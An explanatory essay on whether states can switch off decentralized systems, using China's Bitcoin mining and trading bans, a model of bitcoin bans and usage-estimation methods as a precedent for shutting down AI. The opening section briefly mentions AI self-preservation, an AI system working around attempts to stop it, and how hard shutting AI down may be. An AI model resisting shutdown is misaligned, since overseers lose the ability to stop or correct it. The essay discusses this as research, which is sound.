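# Can states switch off decentralized systems once economies depend on them? Cryptocurrency bans and what they imply for AI

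## What it means for a state to switch off a decentralized system

Bitcoin, a digital currency that has run since January 2009, is the best-known decentralized system. Many independent participants run a decentralized system, and there is no single operator whom a state can order to stop it. Bitcoin's users run it on computers in many countries, without a company or central bank in charge. China, India, Nigeria and other states have tried to ban Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies or cut them off from the banks, but Bitcoin is still running.

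In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) question the common reply that people could simply turn a dangerous AI off. Several of their reasons are more social than technical. AI systems might come to run energy grids, or hold know-how that people have lost, until shutting them down becomes "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible". Some people would also fight a shutdown, and the paper draws a comparison with existing technology: "we cannot permanently shut down all illegal websites or shut down Bitcoin".

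The passage is a few sentences long and cites no bans. Hendrycks and colleagues use Bitcoin only as a parallel for resistance, and they compare AI to the internet when discussing dependence. Bitcoin might therefore be a good precedent for users who resist a shutdown but a poor guide to an economy that cannot do without a system.

Research on AI shutdown usually addresses the more technical question of whether an AI system would accept being stopped or work around the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues list that worry separately, under "self-preservation". Societal-level shutdownability is whether a society can in practice stop an AI system, given who runs it, who needs it and who would resist. Even an AI that halts at once on command will keep running if nobody with access to the command is willing to use it. Bitcoin is a fairly clean test of this because the software has no stake in its own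 survival. It persists because of its users and how they have arranged their machines.

### How Bitcoin works, and where a state can reach it

To stop Bitcoin, a state needs a control point, which is a party that users need and the state can give orders to, such as a bank, exchange, power supplier or data centre. Only some parts of the system have one.

Bitcoin's nodes are the computers that hold its ledger, a list of every Bitcoin payment ever made. Each full node, which can be an ordinary computer, stores a copy of the ledger, checks new payments against the same rules and passes them on. A single government cannot control Bitcoin through its nodes, because its police can seize only those in its own country. The nodes abroad would keep running, and one surviving copy of the ledger would be enough to restart from.

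Bitcoin payments are recorded on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger. Miners decide which payments enter the ledger and in what order, so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. They bundle payments into a block and race to find a number that passes a mathematical test, which they can do only by trial and error. About every ten minutes, one of them succeeds, adds a block to the ledger, and collects new bitcoin and fees. The computing power that miners devote to this is called the hashrate. Marino and Juels (2025) write in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that nobody can halt or control transactions without a majority of a blockchain's nodes. For Bitcoin, the relevant majority is of hashrate, and whoever held it for long enough could keep payments out of the ledger. Large-scale mining needs warehouses of specialized machines and a lot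 of electricity, so a state can act through the power company against miners, but only those inside the country. When miners leave the network, it makes the test easier, so the remaining miners can keep adding blocks.

A wallet holds the private keys, the secret numbers that authorize payments. If a company keeps the keys for its customers, a court can order the company to block an account. If the user keeps them in a self-custodial wallet, the state can threaten or arrest the user but has nobody else to give an order to.

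Most people come to cryptocurrency through an exchange and a bank. *Decrypting Crypto*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (Reuter, 2025), describes the usual steps. A buyer sends ordinary money from a bank account to an exchange such as Binance or Coinbase. The exchange either sells the buyer tokens or finds another user who will. The buyer can leave the tokens there, withdraw them to a self-custodial wallet, or send them to an exchange in another country, where someone sells them for local money. Exchanges and banks are the strongest control points because they are few, they need licences, and nearly every newcomer has to use them. A banking ban uses this control by stopping banks from serving cryptocurrency businesses, without outlawing ownership.

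The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and Silvergate in the United States in March 2023 gives some idea of how much banks matter to cryptocurrency, since all three had served cryptocurrency businesses. Reuter compared weekly flows of stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar) out of North America with flows out of other regions, over the five weeks before and after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. The two had moved in parallel until then. North American flows then dropped by almost ten standard deviations relative to the rest, and returned to normal in the following weeks. Losing three banks did not matter for long while others were open, but a banking ban is meant to close every bank to cryptocurrency businesses and keep them closed.

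Stablecoins have a control point that Bitcoin lacks, because a company issues most of them. A customer pays the issuer a dollar, the issuer creates a token, and later it buys the token back. The two most popular, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, were together worth more than $215 billion in June 2025. Marino and Juels note that issuers can block listed addresses and freeze or confiscate tokens. But a government with no authority over the issuer can only ask it to do so. Stablecoins also move on blockchains such as Ethereum, which process payments and run programs, including some that nobody can alter once they are in place.

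That leaves peer-to-peer (P2P) trading, in which individuals buy and sell directly, without an exchange holding the money. The buyer makes an ordinary bank transfer or hands over cash, and the seller releases the tokens. The bank sees one person paying another. A state can block the websites where traders find each other, but the traders can move to a chat group. The state can also prosecute traders one at a time.

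Marino and Juels conclude that states can sometimes control the points where people enter and leave the system, but that there may be no practical way to stop a harmful transaction on the blockchain itself. Users can also evade the entry and exit controls by choosing exchanges that have poor identity checks or are in countries without rules, or by using mixers, services that hide where tokens came from. This argument rests on how the technology works and on its appeal to money launderers. It shows that a determined user can evade the controls, but the software's design can't tell us how many ordinary users would take the trouble.

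They argue that as stablecoins spread, people may have less need to change them back into ordinary money. A shopkeeper who takes USDT from customers and pays the wholesaler in USDT doesn't need an exchange. If that becomes common, banks and exchanges will become less useful as control points while more of the economy comes to rely on the system, so a ban that would have worked earlier may no longer work.

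### Three senses of switching off

People who disagree about whether a ban "worked" often have different outcomes in mind. The strongest is a global halt, where the system stops working everywhere. A weaker outcome is national removal, where the system runs elsewhere but has no material use inside the country. The weakest is suppression, where use continues but is smaller than it would have been without the ban.

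Suppose that people in some country trade $100 million of cryptocurrency a month, and that without a ban this would rise to $150 million within a year. The government closes the exchanges and bars banks from serving them. A year later, people still trade $60 million a month directly with one another. Bitcoin still runs worldwide, so there is no global halt, and $60 million is too much to call national removal. But the ban has suppressed $90 million a month of trade. Now suppose instead that trade had risen to $120 million. Use would have grown despite the ban, but the ban would still have suppressed $30 million a month. Nobody can observe the $150 million, so researchers have to estimate it from similar countries or from the trend before the ban.

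Hendrycks and colleagues' sentence about Bitcoin is true if it refers to a global halt, which no state has achieved. But a government trying to protect its currency or power supply can get much of what it wants from suppression, so Bitcoin's survival elsewhere is weak evidence that bans fail. For AI, which sense of "switching off" matters depends on the danger. Removing a system from one country does little good if it can do catastrophic harm from another.

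### Leakage and dependence

Leakage is activity that survives a ban by going underground, moving abroad or changing form. China has examples of each. Traders who stayed in China moved their trading abroad. Binance's website does not open there without a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. Yet Reuter estimates that Binance was the most important exchange for Chinese wallets in 2024, sending them about $32 billion in stablecoins and receiving $21 billion. International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) reports an estimate from Chainalysis, a blockchain data company, of how much mainland users moved peer-to-peer. Companies in the United States and Europe then had to check for themselves who owned the wallets and where the money came from. A ban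 can therefore leave regulators knowing less about the remaining activity than they knew before.

Dependence is the loss that users, firms or the state would suffer if the system stopped and no substitute were ready. The size of the market doesn't measure this loss. Reuter puts stablecoin flows in 2024 at 7.7% of GDP in Latin America and the Caribbean and 6.7% in Africa and the Middle East, but these percentages are not the share of each economy that depends on stablecoins. The flows include every transfer into, out of and within the region, whereas GDP counts only value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms. Someone who moves the same $1,000 to an exchange and back once a month generates $24,000 of transfers in a year without necessarily producing anything.

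Reuter estimates that $153 billion of stablecoins moved in and out of China in 2024, but that the net inflow was only about $18 billion. Transfers within the country came to less than $5 billion, which suggests that people used stablecoins mainly to move money across the border and rarely to pay each other at home. If the flows had stopped, some savers and exporters would have been worse off, but shops and factories would mostly have carried on.

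Even a net figure leaves out what substitutes people have, so two countries with equal volumes can depend on cryptocurrency to different degrees. If stablecoins stop, a family that receives money from abroad in them pays a higher fee if it can use a bank, but may lose the money if no bank is within reach. Fortune (2023), describing that year's Chainalysis findings, gives two cases that differ in this way. In the Philippines, many people had relied for income on Axie Infinity, a game that paid its players in tokens, before the tokens lost their value. In Pakistan, people bought cryptocurrency to protect their savings from a falling currency, which they could also do with gold or dollar bills, though less conveniently.

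### How researchers estimate use by country

A blockchain shows every transfer and the addresses at both ends, but not the owners' names or countries. Anyone estimating how much cryptocurrency people in Nigeria or China use has to guess where those owners live.

The most widely used estimates come from Chainalysis, which starts from visits to exchanges' websites. In Reuter's example, 100 bitcoin move from one exchange to another. The sending exchange gets 70% of its website visitors from country X and 30% from country Y, while the receiving exchange gets half from X and half from Z. Chainalysis would record 35 bitcoin moving within X, 35 from X to Z, 15 from Y to X and 15 from Y to Z. These figures are accurate only if visitors do not disguise their location and users in every country make transfers of the same average size. The second condition does not hold, since Reuter finds an average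 transfer of about $35,000 in North America and $11,500 in Asia and the Pacific.

Reuter's own method infers a wallet's region from how it is used. Some owners buy a readable name for their wallet, and a language model guesses a region from it; *pijiu*, Chinese for beer, suggests Asia. Other wallets deal almost entirely with exchanges that serve one region. These clues gave 346,201 wallets a presumed region. A second model learned the patterns common to wallets from each region, such as the hours when they are active, whether those hours shift with daylight saving time, and which exchanges and tokens they use. It picks the right region out of five 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A further model separates China from the rest of Asia and the Pacific with 79% accuracy.

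Those scores are less reliable than they look because the "right" answers are themselves inferred. A Chinese speaker in Vancouver may well choose a Chinese name, and Singapore and Perth keep the same time as Beijing. The data also leave out Tron, a blockchain that carries a large share of all USDT. Some of these errors would make the Chinese total too high and others too low.

The two methods roughly agree on worldwide stablecoin flows in 2024, at about $2.0 trillion by Reuter's count and $1.7 trillion by Chainalysis's. But for China, Reuter estimates $153 billion in gross flows and Chainalysis $28 billion, and their net flow estimates differ a hundredfold. Reuter attributes the gap to VPNs, which probably explain most of it, because a Chinese trader who reaches Binance through a server in Japan appears to be visiting from Japan.

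When a ban pushes people onto VPNs, web-traffic estimates for the country fall even if nobody stops trading, so a before-and-after comparison will make the ban look more effective than it was. P2P trading has a similar effect, because cash payments and transfers between two customers of the same exchange leave no trace on a blockchain. Pakistan came eighth in the 2023 Chainalysis index although trading there was formally illegal, and Fortune cautioned that even that ranking might miss part of the market because so many deals were informal.

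Country rankings of cryptocurrency use are also hard to interpret because each firm weights its data differently. Chainalysis' *2025年加密货币地理报告* (2025), a Chinese posting of the firm's yearly report on cryptocurrency by country, ranks 151 countries on four kinds of use, adjusted for population and purchasing power, with India and the United States at the top. TRM Labs, another blockchain-data firm, also combines blockchain volumes with web traffic and scales the result to each economy, reasoning that a dollar of cryptocurrency means more where people make $100 of payments a year than where they make $10,000. The order changes again in unadjusted dollars. TRM Labs' *Q1 2026 Global Crypto Adoption Index* (2026) has the United States first with $212 billion of retail activity in the quarter and India fourth with $46 billion, behind South Korea and Russia. A country can also rise in any of these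 rankings because use fell faster elsewhere, so a high or rising rank under a ban does not show that the ban failed to suppress use.

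## When a ban should work in theory

A shopkeeper who accepts bitcoin needs someone else to accept it later. If a state scares off enough of those people, bitcoin becomes useless as money in that country, even though the network is still running. In *Banning bitcoin*, Hendrickson and Luther (2017) used a mathematical model to work out how severe the punishment has to be to cause this. The model covers removing bitcoin from use in one country and includes no way to halt the network worldwide.

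### A model of people who meet to trade

Each person in the model makes one good and wants several others. Some people start with a unit of official money, some with a bitcoin, and the rest with neither. Nobody can hold more than one unit or spend part of it, so a purchase always swaps one unit for one good. The seller then has money to spend, and the buyer consumes the good, makes a new one and becomes a seller.

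People can see which money others hold and choose whom to approach, but cannot tell who works for the government. Government agents trade like everyone else, except that they refuse bitcoin and punish anyone who offers it to them. When a buyer reaches a seller, it is random whether the buyer wants what that seller has made.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | government agents' share of the population |
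| m | chance that a bitcoin holder meets a seller in a given round |
| q | chance that the buyer wants the seller's good |
| a | chance that a private seller accepts bitcoin |
| U | benefit to the buyer of consuming the good |
| C | cost to the seller of making it |
| P | penalty for offering bitcoin to a government agent |
| s | cost of storing a bitcoin for one round |
| r | discount rate: how much less people value a benefit that comes a round later |
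| V₁ | value of holding a bitcoin, counting everything that follows from it |
| V₀ | value of being a seller with no money, counted in the same way |

The value of holding a bitcoin is then given by:

rV₁ = mq(1 − g)a(U + V₀ − V₁) − mgP − s

The left side is that value expressed per round. The first term on the right is the expected gain from spending the bitcoin. To spend it, the holder has to meet a seller whose good they want, and the seller has to be a private person who accepts bitcoin. The holder then gets U and goes from buyer (V₁) to seller (V₀). The second term is the expected penalty from running into a government agent, and the last is the storage cost.

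### The penalty that stops bitcoin

A seller will take bitcoin only if having it is worth at least the cost of making the good, so V₁ − V₀ must be at least C. At the break-even point V₁ − V₀ equals C, and U + V₀ − V₁ becomes U − C, the total gain from the trade. Now suppose that storage is free, that people don't discount the future, and that the seller can neither barter nor earn official money. The left side and s drop out, leaving mq(1 − g)a(U − C) = mgP. Dividing both sides by mg gives the threshold:

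P = q(1 − g)a(U − C)/g

Suppose buyers want the good half the time (q = 0.5), every private seller accepts bitcoin (a = 1), and the gain from trade is 10. If government agents are a fifth of the population, a bitcoin holder gains 10 in 40% of meetings with sellers, or 4 per meeting on average. The holder also incurs the penalty in 20% of meetings, so a penalty of 20 cancels the gain, and nobody will accept bitcoin if the penalty is higher. If government agents are only 5% of the population, the threshold rises to 95. Both thresholds halve if only half of private sellers accept bitcoin (a = 0.5), and double if the gain from trade doubles.

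The value of a currency depends on whether people expect others to accept it. In the earlier example of a government with a fifth of the population, suppose the penalty is 10, half the threshold. Accepting bitcoin is still worthwhile if every private seller does it. If people come to believe that fewer than half of private sellers will accept it, it is no longer worthwhile, and the remaining sellers stop too. So a ban with a fairly mild penalty can succeed if the announcement makes people doubt that others will accept bitcoin.

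### How size and punishment trade off

An earlier version of the model, in *The Political Economy of Bitcoin* (Hendrickson, Hogan and Luther, 2016), had no punishments. In it, a large enough government could drive out bitcoin just by refusing to accept it. Luther explains why in a later essay for AIER, an American free-market research institute. If the government took part in only 1% of transactions, people might happily use a slightly better money for the rest, but if it took part in 99%, hardly anyone would bother with a second money for the remaining 1%.

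The short formula doesn't show this result, because P reaches zero only when everyone works for the government. The result comes from the terms left out. A seller who takes a bitcoin gives up the chance to barter or to earn official money until someone else takes the bitcoin. Let W be the value of those lost chances per round, plus the costs of storage and discounting. If a bitcoin holder meets a seller every round, the threshold becomes:

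P = [q(1 − g)a(U − C) − W]/g

With the same numbers as before, the penalty needed is:

| Government share (g) | W = 0 | W = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 295 |
| 5% | 95 | 55 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 60% | 3.3 | 0 |

When W is 2, a government with 60% of the population does not need to punish anyone. Few governments do close to 60% of a country's buying and selling, so in this example most would also have to punish people. Hendrickson and Luther show that a government of any size can make a ban work if its penalty is severe enough, but the required penalty grows without limit as the government's share approaches zero.

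W is larger where everyone accepts the official currency, because a seller stuck with a bitcoin misses more sales. That lowers the threshold, so a ban should be easier in a country where people trust the official currency. Luther points out in the AIER essay that a government can therefore also fight bitcoin by improving its own currency.

Ukraine did something similar against the dollar in the 1990s. After inflation of about 10,000%, Ukrainians had turned to dollars and were wary of the new national currency, the hryvnia. According to *Dual-Currency Economies as Multiple-Payment Systems* (Craig and Waller, 2000), the government outlawed payment in dollars but also made it easy to open a currency-exchange booth. Competition between the booths lowered the cost of changing $100 to about 50 cents. People could then hold hryvnias without much worry, since they could quickly change them back into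 dollars if inflation returned, and dollar use fell significantly. The paper does not separate the effect of the law from that of the booths, so we can't tell from this case how much punishment contributed.

There is better evidence that refusal alone changes behaviour, although it comes from a laboratory. In *Competing Currencies in the Laboratory*, Jiang and Zhang (2017) had two groups of volunteers trade using worthless red and blue tokens, one colour for each group. The volunteers rejected the other group's token only 6.7% of the time. When Jiang and Zhang added computer-controlled traders that accepted only their own group's token, and told everyone about this policy, the rejection rate rose to 57% without any penalties. The volunteers still accepted the foreign token more than 40% of the time, even though neither token had any advantage over the other. Many people, by contrast, choose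 bitcoin because it does something that their own currency doesn't.

### Why some users would remain

Private people in the model all gain the same amount from a trade, so they all stop at once when the penalty passes the threshold. Real users gain different amounts. A Russian draft bill of 2014, which never became law, proposed fines of $750 to $1,250 for individuals. Suppose the fine is $1,000, government agents are 5% of the population, and q and a are as before. The fine then deters anyone who gains less than about $105 from a bitcoin purchase, such as someone saving $2 in card fees, but perhaps not someone buying illegal drugs.

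Luther reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, although he opposes such bans. Most people prefer to obey the law, and they have little reason to risk punishment to buy milk and bread with bitcoin. Users also find it hard to stay anonymous when they have to collect what they bought, since the seller may be a police officer. Luther thinks a determined government would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to eliminate every bitcoin payment, but could easily reduce bitcoin to "a niche currency".

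The users who remain can be hard to dislodge because they can seek each other out. Hendrickson and colleagues found that if some people refuse official money and deal only in bitcoin, the government has to be larger to drive it out, and sometimes no government is large enough. They also describe Silk Road, a website where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoin. The FBI shut it down in October 2013, and a successor was running by November. A year later the authorities closed that one too, and another site launched under the same name within hours.

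Luther makes an exception for countries with a badly managed currency or a large black market, such as Venezuela. If people already have to break the law to buy lunch, another penalty for using bitcoin won't deter them much, and they can expect the same of the seller. In the model, W is low because official money is worth little, and a is high. Distrust of the naira may have weakened Nigeria's banking ban in this way. Hendrickson and colleagues also expected bitcoin to do best where inflation is high or the informal economy is large, but they called these "casual predictions" and did not test them.

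### How realistic the assumptions are

Hendrickson and Luther put no limit on the penalty and assume that imposing it costs the government nothing. They acknowledge that a government might be unable to afford a harsh penalty, or might lose the supporters who keep it in power by imposing one. They suggest such a government could rely more on refusing bitcoin in its own transactions and less on punishment.

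The model also treats a small chance of a large penalty as a fair substitute for a large chance of a small one. But research on crime, summarized in the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, suggests that the chance of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. If bitcoin users are like other offenders, a government with 5% of the population can't match one with 20% just by raising the penalty from 20 to 95, and has to catch more people. The method of enforcement may matter too. *A search-theoretic model of legal and illegal currency* (Curtis and Waller, 2000) models fines for using a foreign currency and finds that only some enforcement methods drive the currency out.

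Exchanges give a government an easy way to catch more people. It can require them to identify their customers, trace a suspicious payment back to an exchange, and demand the customer's name. The model has no exchanges or banks, only chance meetings between individuals, so it leaves out the control points that real bans mostly use. An exchange that refuses customers and reports them does much the same job as a government agent, so g is larger than it would be if only officials counted. The model therefore probably understates what a small government can do.

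The model also leaves out courts. Everyone in it expects the ban to last forever, but a court can overturn a real ban, as India's Supreme Court did with that country's banking ban. Bitcoin costs almost nothing to store, so a user who expects a court to overturn the ban can keep their bitcoin and wait.

The model also assumes that nobody can go abroad. In *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, Auer and Claessens (2018) tested whether national rules matter in a market that crosses borders. They collected 151 news reports about regulation from January 2015 to June 2018 and looked at how cryptocurrency markets reacted. On unfavourable news, bitcoin's price fell by an average of about 3% over 24 hours, and news of bans had some of the largest effects. The number of active addresses also responded, so the reaction was probably more than speculation. Auer and Claessens argue that national rules had an effect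 because people depended on regulated firms at home and often needed a foreign bank account to trade elsewhere. At times bitcoin cost over 50% more in South Korea than in the United States, a gap that would have closed quickly if traders could have moved freely between the two markets.

The barrier was leaky even then. When China hinted at strict rules in January 2017, bitcoin trading shifted heavily into other Asian currencies. The barrier is probably leakier now that people can move stablecoins between countries without a foreign bank account.

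*The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, by Feinstein and Werbach, found no systematic sign that regulation makes traders leave a country or move to it. This is weak evidence about bans, since most of the measures studied were milder, such as licences and fraud cases. *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (2020), a summary of the research in The Regulatory Review, notes that a few "hard bans" did affect domestic trading.

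Miners can be in a different country from the users. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a government that ordered its own miners to reject certain bitcoin payments would only make those payments slower and more expensive, and many governments would probably have to act together to have a lasting effect. One country's ban still has some effect abroad. Luther argues that when Chinese users give up bitcoin, it becomes less useful to people in other countries because they have fewer people to trade with.

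The model also assumes that bitcoin is useful only if other people accept it. Jon Matonis, the founding director of the Bitcoin Foundation, predicted that a ban would work about as well as alcohol prohibition did in the 1920s. Luther replied in the Cato Institute article that a drinker can enjoy homemade gin even if nobody else drinks it, whereas money is useless to someone who can't spend it. This is a good answer for bitcoin as everyday money, but someone who uses cryptocurrency to save or to move money abroad doesn't need local shops to accept it. They need only one buyer at the other end, who may be in another country. Reuter's estimates suggest that most Chinese use of stablecoins is of this kind, so a ban could stop shops from accepting bitcoin and still leave much of the demand in place. The assumption fails altogether for things that a person can use alone, such as gin and some AI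 models.

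## China's bans on bitcoin mining and trading

In 2019 China had about three quarters of the world's bitcoin mining, and a few years earlier it also had the largest exchanges. The state owns the big banks and most of the power grid and filters the internet, so it had more control points than almost any other government. It used them against mining and trading in stages over more than a decade. A large mine is hard to hide, while a trader needs only a phone and someone to trade with.

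### The orders from 2013 to 2022

China first restricted bitcoin on 5 December 2013, when the People's Bank of China (the central bank) and four other agencies told banks and payment companies not to deal in it or serve businesses that did. They classed bitcoin as a virtual commodity, which individuals could still trade at their own risk. The exchanges stayed open and kept growing.

In September 2017 seven agencies banned initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling tokens it has just created, and told trading platforms to stop exchanging tokens for yuan. China Banking News counts this as the central bank's first crackdown on the domestic market. The largest exchanges ended yuan trading within two months. The central bank later said the yuan's share of worldwide bitcoin trading had fallen from over 90% to under 1%. The earlier figure was too high, because the exchanges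 charged no fees until January 2017 and traders could inflate the volume by selling to themselves, but the public market in yuan did close. Huobi and OKCoin, two of the largest exchanges, kept serving Chinese customers through websites abroad, where buyers paid sellers by ordinary bank transfer.

Miners faced less pressure until 2021. In April 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, proposed adding mining to its list of industries to eliminate, but dropped the idea that November. On 21 May 2021 a financial stability committee of the central government announced a crackdown on mining and trading, and the provinces carried it out. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) attributes the crackdown to rising demand for energy and coal. Inner Mongolia, a coal region, opened a platform for the public to report mining companies and soon after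 proposed tough penalties for them. In June Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days. The central bank called in banks and payment companies the same month. They promised to screen for cryptocurrency speculators and cut off their funds, according to the People's Bank of China's *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions* (2021).

On 24 September 2021 the government published the two notices that people usually mean by China's Bitcoin ban. The People's Bank of China justified the first, the *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, on the grounds that speculation disrupted the financial market and fed gambling, fraud and money laundering. Nine other bodies signed it, including the Supreme People's Court, the police ministry and the foreign-exchange regulator, according to the Library of Congress'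 *China* (2021). Its key sentence, as reported in Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation on virtual currency trading, speculation* (2021), is that "all virtual-currency-related business activities are illegal".

Chinese police cannot raid an exchange in another country, so the ten bodies targeted the people in China whom foreign exchanges relied on. Foreign exchanges could no longer legally serve mainland residents online. Their employees in China faced investigation, according to Baker McKenzie's *China's central bank declares all cryptocurrency transactions illegal* (2021). Davis Polk's *China further tightens controls over crypto transactions* adds that nobody in China could legally provide the exchanges with marketing, payment, settlement or technical services. Huobi closed its mainland accounts by the end of 2021.

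The notice made contracts to trade bitcoin void, though it did not make owning bitcoin a crime. A buyer who pays a stranger and receives nothing therefore cannot expect a court to help, which makes every private trade riskier even without police enforcement.

The second notice, from the planning agency and ten other departments, covered mining. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that the notice banned new mines and added success in stopping them to the state's energy-saving assessments of local governments. Existing mines had to wind down. Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*, a Chinese news article on the campaign, reports that the agency also put mining on the elimination list after all, and that some miners had disguised their operations as cloud-computing or data centres.

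In November 2021, China's planning agency said its crackdown would focus on industrial-scale mines and on state-owned entities that mined (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). In June 2022, Shanghai's authorities told every data-centre operator in the city to search its own premises and sign a pledge not to mine. An operator that broke the pledge would pay more for electricity and get a mark on its public credit record (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2022, *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知*).

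### How the network survived

Nothing in Bitcoin's software detects that a government has closed a mine. The software only measures how long blocks take. Every 2,016 blocks, each node compares the time those blocks took with the 14 days they should have taken at ten minutes each, and changes the difficulty of the miners' test in proportion:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days ÷ days the last 2,016 blocks took)

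If half the world's miners shut down just after a reset, the remaining miners together make half as many guesses per minute as before. A block then takes 20 minutes on average, and the next reset comes after 28 days. At that reset, the formula halves the difficulty, and blocks take ten minutes again.

If half the network's computing power shuts down midway between two difficulty resets, the first 1,008 blocks take 7 days and the other 1,008 take 14. The total is 21 days instead of the usual 14, so the reset lowers the difficulty only to two thirds of its old level. Blocks then take about 13 minutes each until the next reset, almost 19 days later, brings them back to ten minutes.

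While blocks are slow, users wait longer and bid up fees, because each block holds a limited number of payments. Nobody loses any coins, and payments already in the ledger stay there.

The reset also raises the earnings of the miners who remain. Until it happens, they find as many blocks per day as before, because neither their machines nor the test has changed. The reset then makes the test half as hard, so the same machines earn twice as much bitcoin. The more miners a state removes, the more everyone else gains by expanding, including miners in the same country who think they can hide.

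If 90% of mining power disappeared just after a difficulty reset, blocks would take 100 minutes and the next reset would be 140 days away. That reset could cut the difficulty by at most a factor of four, so blocks would still take 25 minutes for another 35 days. Bitcoin would be barely usable for almost half a year, unless its users agreed on a software change to lower the difficulty sooner. It would also be easier to attack, because an attacker would need far less computing power for a majority. China's share of mining in 2021 was too small to cause a disruption on this scale.

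The actual outcome was closer to the first example. Four resets in a row, from late May to mid-July 2021, cut the difficulty by about 45% in total. The largest cut came on 3 July, when the difficulty fell 28%, which means blocks had taken about 14 minutes on average since the previous reset.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the worldwide hashrate's low point at 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on 27 June. The hashrate had recovered to 194 by 21 December, almost its level before the ban, and reached a new high of 248 in February 2022. The 45% fall in difficulty, which averages over weeks, is a better measure of the damage than the 70% fall implied by the June low. Nobody can observe the hashrate directly, so analysts estimate it from the number of blocks miners find, which on any single day depends partly on luck. The Centre's figures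 imply an average of about 120 for June as a whole.

The 45% fall in mining difficulty is good evidence that the crackdown actually closed mines, because miners who only disguised their location would not have slowed the network down. Close to half the world's mining machines must have been off for a time, and no country other than China had enough of them to account for that.

### Where the machines went

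China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban. It dropped from 75.5% of the worldwide hashrate in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Over the same period, the United States' share rose from 4.1% to 16.8%, and the share of Kazakhstan, which borders China and has plenty of coal, rose from 1.4% to 8.2%. The worldwide total was growing, so Chinese mining did not necessarily shrink.

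Chinese miners were also used to moving their machines before they went abroad. Each year many trucked them from Xinjiang in the northwest, where power comes mainly from coal, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower is cheap. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% at the start of the season to 61% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to under 10%.

The United States gained the most hashrate after the ban. Its hashrate rose from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022, when it had 38% of the world total. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had more than half of the US hashrate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests cheap electricity, available sites and favourable state laws as reasons for the growth. Not all of the added hashrate came from Chinese equipment, because American mining was already growing faster than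 the network before the ban and companies were buying new machines.

Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's mining by August 2021, but its electricity supply could not keep up. Power cuts began towards the end of the year, and a week-long internet shutdown the following January forced miners to stop. The government raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered miners, and Kazakhstan's share fell to 13%. Some of the energy problem that China had got rid of had therefore moved to Kazakhstan within six months. The Centre cites research suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse, which is plausible because miners gave up Sichuan's hydropower and many of them went to Kazakhstan, which runs on coal.

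### Why the Chinese share fell to zero and came back

The Cambridge series puts China's share of bitcoin mining at 34.3% in June 2021, zero in July and August, 22.3% in September and 21.1% in January 2022. The zero is partly an artefact of how the Centre collects its data, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence that a state can remove mining from its territory.

Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the rewards among them. A pool can see each miner's IP address. Four pools give the Centre country totals based on these addresses. Together they had about 37% of the worldwide hashrate in 2021. Three of the four began in China, so the sample probably contained too many Chinese miners from the start. A miner who connects through a VPN or another proxy server appears to be wherever that server is.

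A mining industry cannot go from nothing to 22% of the world's total in a month. Miners would have to find buildings, power and cooling that inspectors would not notice, then install hundreds of thousands of machines. The Centre considers it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped for long, but hid behind foreign proxies when the ban came in and felt safe enough by September to use Chinese ones again.

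The Centre's own numbers support this. Dividing a country's hashrate by its share gives the world total, and subtracting China leaves everyone else:

| Month | World (exahashes per second) | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 120 | 41 | 79 |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 30 | 106 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 40 | 148 |

From June to August, the rest of the world supposedly gained 42 exahashes per second, almost exactly what China lost. In September, the reported hashrate outside China fell by 15 exahashes per second, even though mining companies abroad were installing machines as fast as they could. A simpler explanation than a real decline is that some of the mining reported as foreign in August was in China all along. If so, about half of China's September total was probably existing mining that had been relabelled, and possibly more, since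 real growth abroad would have hidden part of the shift. This estimate is rough, partly because Iran's reported hashrate also fell sharply between August and January, and some of that fall may have been real.

Hiding behind a distant server costs a miner money because it delays the miner's blocks. When two miners find a block at nearly the same time, the network keeps the block that spreads first, and the other miner earns nothing. Chinese miners therefore had a reason to switch back to local proxies once they were less afraid. Some seem to have kept hiding. In January 2022, 3% of the world's mining still appeared to come from Germany and 2% from Ireland, though as far as the Centre could tell, both countries had hardly any mining.

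Miners found it harder to hide their machines than their addresses. The Centre describes small, scattered operations, often running on off-grid power such as a small hydroelectric dam. Working this way also raises costs, because a miner with fifty machines in a shed pays more per machine than one with fifty thousand in a warehouse.

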